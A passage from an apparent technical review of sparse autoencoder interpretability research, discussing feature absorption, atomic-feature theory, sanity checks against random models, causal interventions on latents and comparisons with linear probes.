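| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

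The proof doesn't require decoder directions to have length one. If they must, as is usual with an L1 penalty, the second latent needs a value of 1.41 on "short" to produce (1, 1). The average penalty then falls only to 0.27, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. A penalty on the number of active latents still gives the full reduction, because it doesn't depend on their values.

An autoencoder trained on this data learned the absorbed solution. When the same features occurred independently, it recovered all of them. Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent's activation fell to 0.22 on inputs that contained both features at full strength, and to zero when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75.

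Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's ability to spell the word. Karvonen and colleagues therefore changed the measure in SAEBench to include partial absorption.

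Absorption is hard to spot from a label. The strongest activations of latent 6510 would all be on S-words, so "starts with S" would seem to be the right label. Bussmann and colleagues trained a 300-latent autoencoder on a small model of children's stories and found a latent that was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent version, "Lily" had its own latent and the corresponding latent no longer responded to it, so someone using that latent to find every mention of a girl or woman would miss mentions of Lily by name.

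Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem, and so can changes to the training data. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly replaced 30 per cent of tokens with "..." to break up words that often appear together. On Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 20, this raised the absorption score (100 is best) from 90.8 to 94.6. Allowing more active latents helped more. At an L0 of 80, the score was 99.0 without masking and slightly lower with it.

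### Concepts that are not single directions

Splitting and absorption can happen even when every feature is a single direction. Some concepts may need more than one direction. For example, there is evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle (see the first section).

Suppose a model's activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. A sparse autoencoder could give each day its own latent and reconstruct each day perfectly with only that latent active. The labels ("Monday", "Tuesday" and so on) would all be correct, but they wouldn't show that the days form a cycle, which the model could be using to compute which day comes next.

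Another autoencoder could use four latents pointing right, left, up and down. If Monday is on the right, Tuesday becomes "right 0.62, up 0.78". The "right" latent is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, so its label might be "days around Monday". These four latents also reconstruct every day perfectly. Paulo and Belrose suggest that runs with different seeds may learn different latents partly because they divide such concepts differently.

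Overlap between latents doesn't reliably reveal a circle either. With one latent per day, neighbouring decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62, which might look like a fault in the dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when both latents are active. They measure interference between two latents as the product of:

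- the dot product of their decoder directions;
- how often they are active together;
- the average product of their values when they are.

If each text mentions only one day, the second number is zero and so is the interference. The overlap then doesn't harm the reconstruction, and it shows which days are next to each other. Finding this structure requires looking at the latents as a group.

### Can an autoencoder recover the true features?

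Even if every feature is a single direction, recovering them all may be impossible. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study this question under several assumptions:

- Each feature is absent with the same probability, independently of the others.
- There are more features than dimensions, and the activation is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength.
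- Features that share dimensions point away from each other, in opposite pairs or like the corners of a polygon.
- The encoder and decoder share their weights and have no biases, there are at least as many latents as features, and the loss is the squared error alone.

According to their first theorem, the true feature directions are then an optimal dictionary. But even with this dictionary, the latent values can be wrong. In one of their examples, three features lie at 120 degrees to each other, like French, dogs and court cases in the first section. If their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. A better encoder would help only a little, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, so no method can recover the original values from it.

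Shrinking can also change which feature looks most important. In another example, two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and mostly cancel out, so their latents are 0.2 and 0. A third feature at right angles to both keeps its true strength of 0.5, so it appears strongest.

These problems go away when features are extremely rare, because almost every activation then contains at most one feature. Cui and colleagues state that the true directions are optimal in that limit, and that they are the only optimal solution if there are exactly as many latents as features.

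The theorems can't be true as generally as stated, because the loss has no sparsity term. A dictionary that points right, left, up and down satisfies the assumptions for the three-concept model and reconstructs every activation exactly. The true directions leave an error in the example above, so they aren't optimal. The uniqueness claim has a similar problem. If a model stores four features pointing right, left, up and down, we can rotate all four latents by 45 degrees and still reconstruct everything perfectly, with two active latents instead of one. A limit of one active latent would rule this out, but the theory has no such limit. The examples of shrinking and vanishing don't depend on these theorems, since they only require an encoder that reads the true directions.

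As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose a loss that gives more weight to errors on coordinates that seem to carry a single feature. They use high variance as a rough sign of such coordinates. On Pythia-160M, the weighting raised the average label score across layers from about 76 to 80 per cent. It is less clear that the latents came closer to the true features, because the score tests descriptions written from a latent's strongest activations, and these can miss the weaker ones. The method also treats individual coordinates as meaningful, though there is no particular reason to expect this in a residual stream.

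### The case for atomic features

So far the evidence suggests that latents depend heavily on dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this is mostly because the dictionaries are too small or too sparse. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and larger autoencoders find more and more of them.

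The atomic theory assumes that each representation is a sum of at most K atoms from a much larger set, and that different combinations of atoms give clearly different representations. The second assumption, which departs from Cui and colleagues, excludes pairs of features that point in opposite directions, because having both at equal strength gives the same representation as having neither.

Peng and colleagues prove that the atoms are essentially unique under these assumptions, provided that they occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any smaller dictionary that describes every representation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active latents. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word on most days. But to describe a tree alone, this person needs another word meaning "without the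 sidewalk". The vocabulary is then as large as if it contained "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a tree alone takes two words instead of one.

Their main result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries too small to hold every atom. Let T(m) be the average number of atoms per input that are not among the m most common. A dictionary with m latents and the right sparsity recovers every atom whose frequency is greater than a constant times T(m), as long as its error is close to the lowest possible. Suppose a dictionary has 4,096 latents and T(4,096) is 0.1. With a constant of 1, the guarantee would cover only atoms present in more than 10 per cent of inputs, which is probably very few. Autoencoders recovered many more in simulations, so they can probably do better than the theorem guarantees.

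The theory makes three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents for concepts common in both. Sufficiently large dictionaries should contain both general and specific latents, so a general latent that disappears through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough.

Peng and colleagues tested these on text embeddings from two models, with 3,072 or 4,096 numbers per embedding. They trained Top-K autoencoders on 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They used one-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7.

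The first prediction held up well. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73 per cent of decoder directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, gave 60 and 66 per cent. For the second prediction, dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, the baseline, at most 15 per cent of directions were shared, and usually about 1 per cent.

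For the third, they used known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of every hierarchy. The letter "a" gives the clearest picture of a general latent that disappears and returns. The table shows how often the best "a" latent was active on words with four different beginnings:

| Latents | k | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
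|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, most of those words activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" instead of the general one. At 131,072, the dictionary contained both the specific latents and the general one. The latents for word beginnings also overlapped less in the larger dictionaries. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, as we would expect if they no longer shared an "a" component.

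### How strong is this case?

The persistence of latents across sizes is the best evidence for the theory, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never have a similarity of 0.7. But the figure of about 70 per cent comes from dictionaries that were hardly wider than the embeddings, or no wider at all, whereas the purpose of a wide dictionary is to find more features than there are dimensions. The latents that appear only in the dictionary of 131,072 can't be checked in the same way, because there is no larger dictionary. The overlap between the two embedding models was also smaller, as only about 11,000 latents in their largest dictionaries, or 8 per cent, had matching activation patterns. The models may well represent different things, but it is still unclear how many of the latents are atoms that any good model would share.

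The table also doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because k rises from 32 to 128 along with it. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. The absorption scores reported by Narayanaswamy and colleagues are consistent with this, since they improved a great deal as L0 rose. If the general latent never disappears at the right k, its return in large dictionaries is not separate evidence that a wider dictionary helps.

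A higher k isn't always better. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 artificial features in which Top-K autoencoders recovered 98.4 per cent of them at k = 20 but only 23.4 per cent at k = 50. Nobody knows the right k for a language model. This makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any splitting in a large dictionary on the wrong choice of k.

Whether general latents return may also depend on how feature strengths vary. The hierarchical version of the theorem assumes that general and specific features occur in many different combinations of strengths. In the punctuation example, a comma always had the activation (1, 1, 0), so one latent could reconstruct it perfectly and a separate punctuation latent was unnecessary. If commas could also give (1, 0.5, 0), reconstructing both cases exactly would require two active latents, and a punctuation latent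 would become useful. Such variation seems plausible for topics, which a text can discuss more or less, but it is less obvious for "starts with S", which is simply true of the word "short".

Peng and colleagues also try to explain the circles. They argue that ordinary atoms can produce curved shapes if they tend to be active in certain combinations, and they show small groups of latents that reproduce such shapes for dates and colours. This evidence is compatible with their theory but doesn't show that the theory explains the circles, because latents can cover a circle whether or not the model builds it from separate atoms.

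### What would decide between the two pictures?

The most useful next step would be to repeat these tests on a language model's residual stream, as Peng and colleagues suggest. Nearly all the evidence for absorption comes from activations of individual tokens, while theirs comes from embeddings of whole texts, so both findings may be correct for the kind of data they came from.

Such a test should fix k in advance by a rule that doesn't refer to splitting or absorption. Peng and colleagues mention a candidate rule from earlier work, choosing the k at which decoder directions overlap least. Researchers would then train dictionaries of increasing size and follow latents such as "starts with S". If the atomic theory is right, this general latent should respond to "short" once the dictionary is large enough, while the latent for "short" remains. If absorption is built into the sparsity objective,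 the general latent should keep missing such words or miss more of them.

A second test would be to apply a meta-SAE to the largest dictionaries. If the latents for common concepts are atoms, the meta-SAE should fail to break them into simpler interpretable parts. If it keeps finding such parts at every dictionary size, the autoencoder has no set of basic units to converge on.

The answer may differ between common and rare concepts. The recovery principle covers only the most common atoms, and in the embedding experiments, more frequently active latents were more likely to persist. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern across seeds in GPT-2. Common latents could therefore be stable, while many rare ones depend on the dictionary's size and sparsity and on the seed. If so, researchers would have to check that each latent is stable before trusting its label.

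## Do latents show what the model computes?

A latent can reappear in every training run and have an accurate label, yet have no effect on what the model does next. Researchers who call a latent "plural subject" may be making any of the following claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent correlates with plural subjects | The label predicts when the latent is active on unseen text |
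| The model uses the latent's direction | Changing the latent's value changes the output more than an equally large change in another direction |
| The latent names a step in the computation | On ordinary text, plural subjects raise the latent, and the raised value helps produce the plural verb |

Suppose activations have three coordinates and the next layer favours a plural verb in proportion to 2x₁ + 3x₃. Plural subjects give the activation (1, 1, 0) and singular subjects give (0, 0, 0). The dictionary has one latent along each axis.

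The first latent meets all the requirements. The second has exactly the same activation pattern, so a labelling test would give it the same label and score, but deleting it changes nothing because the next layer ignores x₂. The third is never active on these sentences, but raising it to 1 promotes plural verbs more strongly than the first latent does, so an experiment that only raises latents would rank it highest.

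### Latents from models that have learned nothing

If high scores show that latents reflect what a model has learned, the same procedure should give low scores on an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with a copy that had its starting weights and with two copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these two randomized copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a negative control, they gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a token appeared, even if the same token had appeared before.

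They trained Top-K autoencoders on all of these and tested automated descriptions of 100 latents from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in the smallest model.

A random network can produce easily labelled latents because it still receives real text. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁Wf₁ + z₂Wf₂ + …, which has the same strengths along new directions. An autoencoder can find these directions even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

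The trained and randomised models had different kinds of latents. Many in the randomised models responded to a single token, such as "small", "trainers" or "tasks", even halfway through the network. The team used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. It was generally lower in the randomised models and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

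Reconstruction scores have the same weakness. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained Top-K autoencoders on the attention and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M. The autoencoders explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variance in nearly every part of the model, and autoencoders trained on an untrained version of the model explained about as much. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that training gives activations a structure suited to producing language but doesn't make them more regular.

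They also argue that 32 active latents could explain at most 6.35 per cent of the variance in pure Gaussian noise with 512 coordinates. That limit is too low, since keeping the 32 coordinates farthest from zero would explain about 32 per cent. The largest coordinates account for a disproportionate share of the variance. The untrained model's activations are still more regular than noise, but the difference is smaller than the paper suggests.

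### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
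- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

The table shows results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The results for each restricted version use the type of random initialization that the team chose for its main results.

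| Version | FVE | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they write that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. No single baseline did well on everything. Their summary takes its probing score from the frozen decoder (0.69, against 0.72 for the fully trained autoencoders) and its RAVEL score from the soft-frozen one (0.73 against 0.72). With five latents, the soft-frozen version lost more than a third of the probing accuracy above chance. The fully trained autoencoders also explained significantly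 more variance in all 30 comparisons across two language models.

The soft-frozen version isn't very random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It could therefore have a similarity of 0.6 to one of the model's features, whereas the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has almost no chance of matching a given feature, but their calculation is for an exact match.

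The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for probing and automated interpretability, since neither test uses the decoder. It did noticeably worse on probing, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretability. That is still a surprising number of latents with accurate descriptions for an encoder with random weights.

The RAVEL result is the most troubling because RAVEL tests interventions. It learns which latents to transfer from one token to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, it may find a useful combination even if no single latent represents a country. At layer 19, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.512 and every restricted version scored between 0.491 and 0.509, so the test barely distinguished them.

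These controls show that a good average score is not enough to conclude that the latents reflect learned computation. The labels can still be correct, since a latent for "trainers" in a random network does respond to "trainers". The controls also don't show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and both teams say explicitly that they don't draw that conclusion. Researchers have to change a particular latent to find out whether the model uses it.

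### Changing one latent at a time

The usual intervention changes the activation x to

x′ = x + (t − zᵢ)dᵢ

where zᵢ is the latent's current value, t is the value the researcher wants and dᵢ is the decoder direction. Setting t to zero deletes the latent's contribution (ablation), and setting t above zᵢ amplifies it. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher measures how its output changes.

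For example, the small autoencoder from the first section encoded the activation (3.1, 2.2) with one active latent, which had a value of 2.1 and the direction (1, 0). Removing that latent's contribution from the activation gives (1, 2.2), and doubling the contribution gives (5.2, 2.2).

Almost any sufficiently large change to an activation will affect the output, so an effect on its own doesn't show that the latent is special. Researchers should compare it with the effect of changing other latents or random directions by about the same amount on the same tokens. The lack of an effect can also mislead. If two latents carry the same information and the next layer needs only one of them, deleting just one will change nothing.

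### Do latents that predict errors cause them?

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders and eight datasets covering subjects such as medicine, science and common misconceptions. Multiple choice makes the effect of an edit easy to measure because the model gives each answer letter a score, called a logit. The margin is the correct letter's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

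The latents did predict errors. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, classifiers using latents at the last token of the prompt rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the choice of latents may matter little. When the team adapted HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false answers, the latents selected by the method reached 77.5 per cent and randomly chosen active latents reached 76.1.

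Many predictive latents also tracked the format of the question. The team measured how strongly each latent depended on the correct answer's letter, the prompt template, the order of the options and features of the text such as its length. They rejected any latent that ranked above the 80th percentile on any of these measures. This filter, with checks for consistency and frequency, reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. The team kept the 300 with the strongest evidence and chose 55 of them, mostly by how their decoder directions aligned with the logits of the right and wrong letters. Of the latents HalluSAE used, 95.5 per cent failed the same test, exceeding the cut-off in every setting where it selected them.

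The team then edited one latent at a time on questions not used in the selection. They made five edits to each latent: deleting it, replacing it with its mean value, and amplifying it by one, two or four standard deviations. The table shows how many answers changed.

| Latents and place of the edit | Edits | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Average size of margin change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
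| Selected, question text | 21,110 | 16 | 17 | 0.158 |
| Random, question text | 15,150 | 1 | 9 | 0.135 |
| Selected, answer options | 20,170 | 19 | 19 | 0.216 |
| Random, answer options | 13,395 | 7 | 4 | 0.159 |
| Selected, last token | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| HalluSAE, last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

On the question and option tokens, the selected latents corrected 0.189 per cent of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058 per cent for random latents. The difference is statistically reliable, but the selected latents also made 36 correct answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones. At the last token, they moved the margin less than random latents did. HalluSAE's latents moved it far more than either set, but without a detectably higher rate of correction. HalluSAE's latents were active on more than half of all inputs, whereas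 the others were typically active on about one in 800.

The same edit could also favour the correct answer under one template or option order and a wrong answer under another. Stronger amplification didn't reliably have a stronger effect. The size of the margin change rose steadily with the size of the edit for only 52 per cent of latent-prompt pairs. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the latents influence the competition between answers but are not the mechanism behind the errors.

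That conclusion applies only to single latents in two small models. If an error depends on dozens of latents at once, as it could, changing one would seldom correct it. The audit does not support the common practice of finding a latent that predicts errors and presenting it as their cause.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start from the weights instead of from examples of text. They compare a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction directly with the language model's own weights:

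1. The dot product of the encoder weights with each token's embedding shows which input tokens would activate the latent.
2. The dot product of the decoder direction with each token's output vector shows which next tokens the latent promotes.
3. Multiplying the decoder direction by the next attention layer's query weights shows how the latent changes what a token looks for in the text before it.
4. Multiplying it by the key weights shows how the latent changes which later tokens attend to this one.

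This doesn't require any text or a second language model to write descriptions. For example, one latent at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its ten most promoted tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, about a quarter of latents in the two Gemma 2 models meet this definition. The exact share means little because it depends on cut-offs that they set at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers is more robust. In Gemma 2, semantic latents are most common in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents in early layers mostly detect input tokens, and those in late layers mostly promote output tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so the two roles are harder to separate in those models.

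They checked the predictions by deleting latents, pairing each semantic latent with one that failed the test but had a decoder direction of similar length and was active on the same token. Deleting the semantic latent had the larger effect on the logit of its predicted token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for their partners. For latents that the weights linked to attention queries, the median effect of deletion on the attention pattern was at least 43 times that of deleting a partner.

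This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, although part of the result is nearly guaranteed. The residual stream carries a latent's contribution forward to the output, so deleting a direction that aligns with "ice" will lower the logit for "ice" unless later layers compensate, which they usually didn't in this experiment. The tests used the prompt where each latent was most active, so the effects on typical text could be much smaller.

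The other three quarters of latents in Gemma 2 are harder to describe in terms of tokens. Some may mainly direct attention. If so, a label could accurately describe the texts that activate a latent without describing what the latent does. In most Gemma layers, the non-semantic latents had stronger links to the next layer's attention.

### The part of the activation that no latent explains

The language model computes with the full activation, which an autoencoder only partly accounts for:

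x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

Here e is the reconstruction error, which later layers can read like any other part of the activation.

A small error can have a large effect on what the next layer computes. In the example with the activation (3.1, 2.2), the bias is (1, 2), the active latent contributes (2.1, 0) and the error is (0, 0.2). After subtracting the bias, the error makes up less than 1 per cent of the activation's squared length. Suppose the next layer computes x₁ + 10x₂. The latent then adds 2.1 to the result and the error adds 2, so an explanation based only on the latent would miss almost half of their combined effect.

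Leaving out the error can also distort an intervention. If a researcher sets the latent to zero and inserts the decoded result, the activation becomes (1, 2). This removes the error along with the latent, so the next layer's result falls by 4.1 instead of 2.1. Liu and Deng avoid this by subtracting only the latent's contribution, which gives (1, 2.2) and leaves the error in place.

Causal analyses that cover several layers include the reconstruction error e as an explicit term for the same reason. The contributions then add up to the model's actual activation, and researchers can measure how much of an effect passes through the error. If deleting a latent in layer 2 changes the activation in layer 5, some of that change may fall outside what the layer 5 autoencoder can reconstruct. Holding the layer 5 error fixed would block this part of the effect, while letting it change preserves the effect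 but adds a step that nobody can interpret.

An error term therefore accounts for what the latents miss but doesn't explain it. If most of an effect passes through the error term, the latents explain at best part of the computation, however clear their labels are.

### Plural nouns and plural verbs

Some interventions have specific, predictable effects. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "the dogs that the woman sees", where the next verb has to agree with "dogs". Latent 134 in the first MLP layer is active on plural nouns. The researchers set its value on "dogs" to the value it normally has on "dog", and then did the reverse.

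To measure the result, they compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs. Their score penalises edits that make a verb more or less likely in both forms, or that change the total probability of words other than these verbs. An edit that merely disrupts the model should therefore score poorly. They then calculated

strength = (score after the edit − score before) / (score of the other sentence − score before)

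A strength of 1 means that changing the latent had the same effect as changing the noun. The same formula can measure the effect of one latent on another. Setting latent 134 to its singular value moved a later latent, which promotes plural verbs, an average of 75 per cent of the way to its own singular value. The edit also strongly affected the choice of verb, and making plural sentences singular was easier than the reverse.

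They found similar latents in dictionaries for the token embeddings of two larger models. In the same kind of sentence, the main plural latent in Llama 3.1 8B had a strength of 0.46 when they lowered it and 0.69 when they raised it. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 0.56 and 0.26.

The work on Pythia also led to a successful correction. After "the boys that the mother", the verb should agree with "mother", but "boys" also influences the model's prediction. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced much of this interference to latent 429 in the fifth attention layer, which copies the plural from "boys" onto later tokens. Removing it from the last token made singular verbs more likely, as they expected. Unlike the multiple-choice audit, this experiment started with a narrow behaviour and an account of how the latent contributed to it.

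The same study shows why an effect on the output isn't enough to establish that the model uses a latent. Raising latent 961 in the fifth MLP layer on the last token strongly promotes plural verbs. But on ordinary inputs such as "the dogs that the woman sees", its value depends on "woman", not "dogs", so the model doesn't use it for agreement over this distance. Other latents are active on plural nouns, but changing them doesn't affect the verb.

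Even the latents that affect the model's output are not separate steps in its computation. For one type of sentence, the strengths of eight plural latents in Pythia's token embeddings add up to 3.6, on a scale where changing the noun counts as 1. The strengths overlap, probably because the latents' directions do, so they can't be treated as shares of the effect. Some other latents influence the verb without any strong link to the rest of the diagram. Their effect may pass through many weak links, or through the part of the activations that the autoencoders don't reconstruct.

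The account also doesn't explain how the last token attends to the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an autoencoder on the queries and keys of the attention head that carries much of the plural signal, then removed its 1,024 latents one at a time. About 11.0 per cent of these removals cut the signal by more than half, but so did 11.6 per cent of removals of random directions, so the test doesn't show that those hundred or so latents are especially important.

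## Do latents explain more than probes, neurons or written descriptions?

Outperforming random directions is a weak test of latents, because researchers have other ways to study a model. They can train a classifier for a concept, read the model's neurons, or have a language model describe an activation in words. If latents match the concepts a model uses, they should outperform at least some of these methods on a task where both can be used.

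### Detecting known concepts

Linear probes offer the most direct comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on latents and on the original activations for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

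Latents can't contain information that the activation lacks, because the encoder computes them from the activation. They could still make that information easier for a probe to learn. With few labelled examples and thousands of coordinates, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns, but if one latent already stands for "basketball player", training only has to pick out that latent.

To build a latent probe, the team encoded the activation at the last token of each text and compared every latent's average value on positive and negative training examples. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them. They tested this probe against logistic regression on the activations, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a probe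 ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone who must choose a method in advance. They picked the method with the best AUC on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with latent probes among the options and once without. This avoided the unfair advantage latents would get from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever did best on the test data. When the labels were noisy or the test data was shifted, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared a latent probe directly with logistic regression.

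| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks, with translated text or altered names, for example | Often worse than logistic regression |

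Under the difficult conditions, a latent probe performed best on the validation data for up to 40 of the tasks, but this didn't lead to better results on the test data.

One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the team translated the test examples into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", would not lead a reader to expect this failure.

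An earlier Anthropic experiment found a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, latents beat probes that saw only the last token 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when they also gave the probes a sensible way to combine tokens, so more than half of the apparent gain came from letting only the latents use the whole text.

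These results show that someone who already knows which concept to look for and has some labelled examples has little reason to train a sparse autoencoder first. They don't show that latents fail to match the model's features, because even true features might give probes only a small advantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out.

Latents also compare poorly with other methods for steering, which means changing activations so that a model's output includes a chosen concept. In a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues (2025), summarised in Peng and colleagues' position paper, prompting and fine-tuning both steered models better than latents did. Four simple methods, including logistic regression and prompting, were also better than latents at detecting the concepts.

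Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025 and announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng and colleagues describe the decision as a response to the two large evaluations above. The evidence isn't entirely independent, because Engels, Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on the probing study and helped write the DeepMind team's later strategy statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and others, December 2025). That statement describes a wider move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems where the team can measure practical progress.

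### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that all of them come from tasks (detection, steering and unlearning) in which the researcher names the concept at the start. A dictionary should be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it supplies a long list of candidates.

Their main examples come from two lines of work. Movva and colleagues used SAEs to look for concepts that predict how much engagement a news headline gets, or which party a congressional speaker belongs to. The headline dictionary contained latents for "protests or actions of dissent", "economic inequality" and "how to" questions. Lindsey and colleagues used latents, or closely related features, to study what a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans the rhyme of a poem.

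Unstable or incomplete latents can still suggest good hypotheses about data, because those hypotheses can be tested separately. Someone who suspects that headlines about protests attract more readers can test this on new headlines, whether or not the language model has a feature for protests. But a claim about how a model plans a rhyme depends on the latent matching something the model uses, so it needs the causal tests described in the previous section.

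The distinction between known and unknown concepts separates successes from failures less neatly than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to discover things they hadn't specified in advance. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style. However, the team found the same flaw using an ordinary logistic regression, which responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

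The result for latents was more favourable on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent kept firing on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. Three language models relabelled 1,000 sentences by vote, and the new labels differed from the originals for a quarter of them. Logistic regression flagged many of the same errors, but on the mislabelled sentences the single latent agreed with the new labels much more often than the regression.

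A regression also finds only one direction per task, the one that best separates the labels, whereas a dictionary can provide several independent candidates. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is an advantage for exploration. The case for it would be more convincing if studies of discovery routinely included a baseline as simple as theirs.

Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts. They cite more recent work where SAEs compare better with other methods, particularly when cost matters.

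### Reading neurons directly

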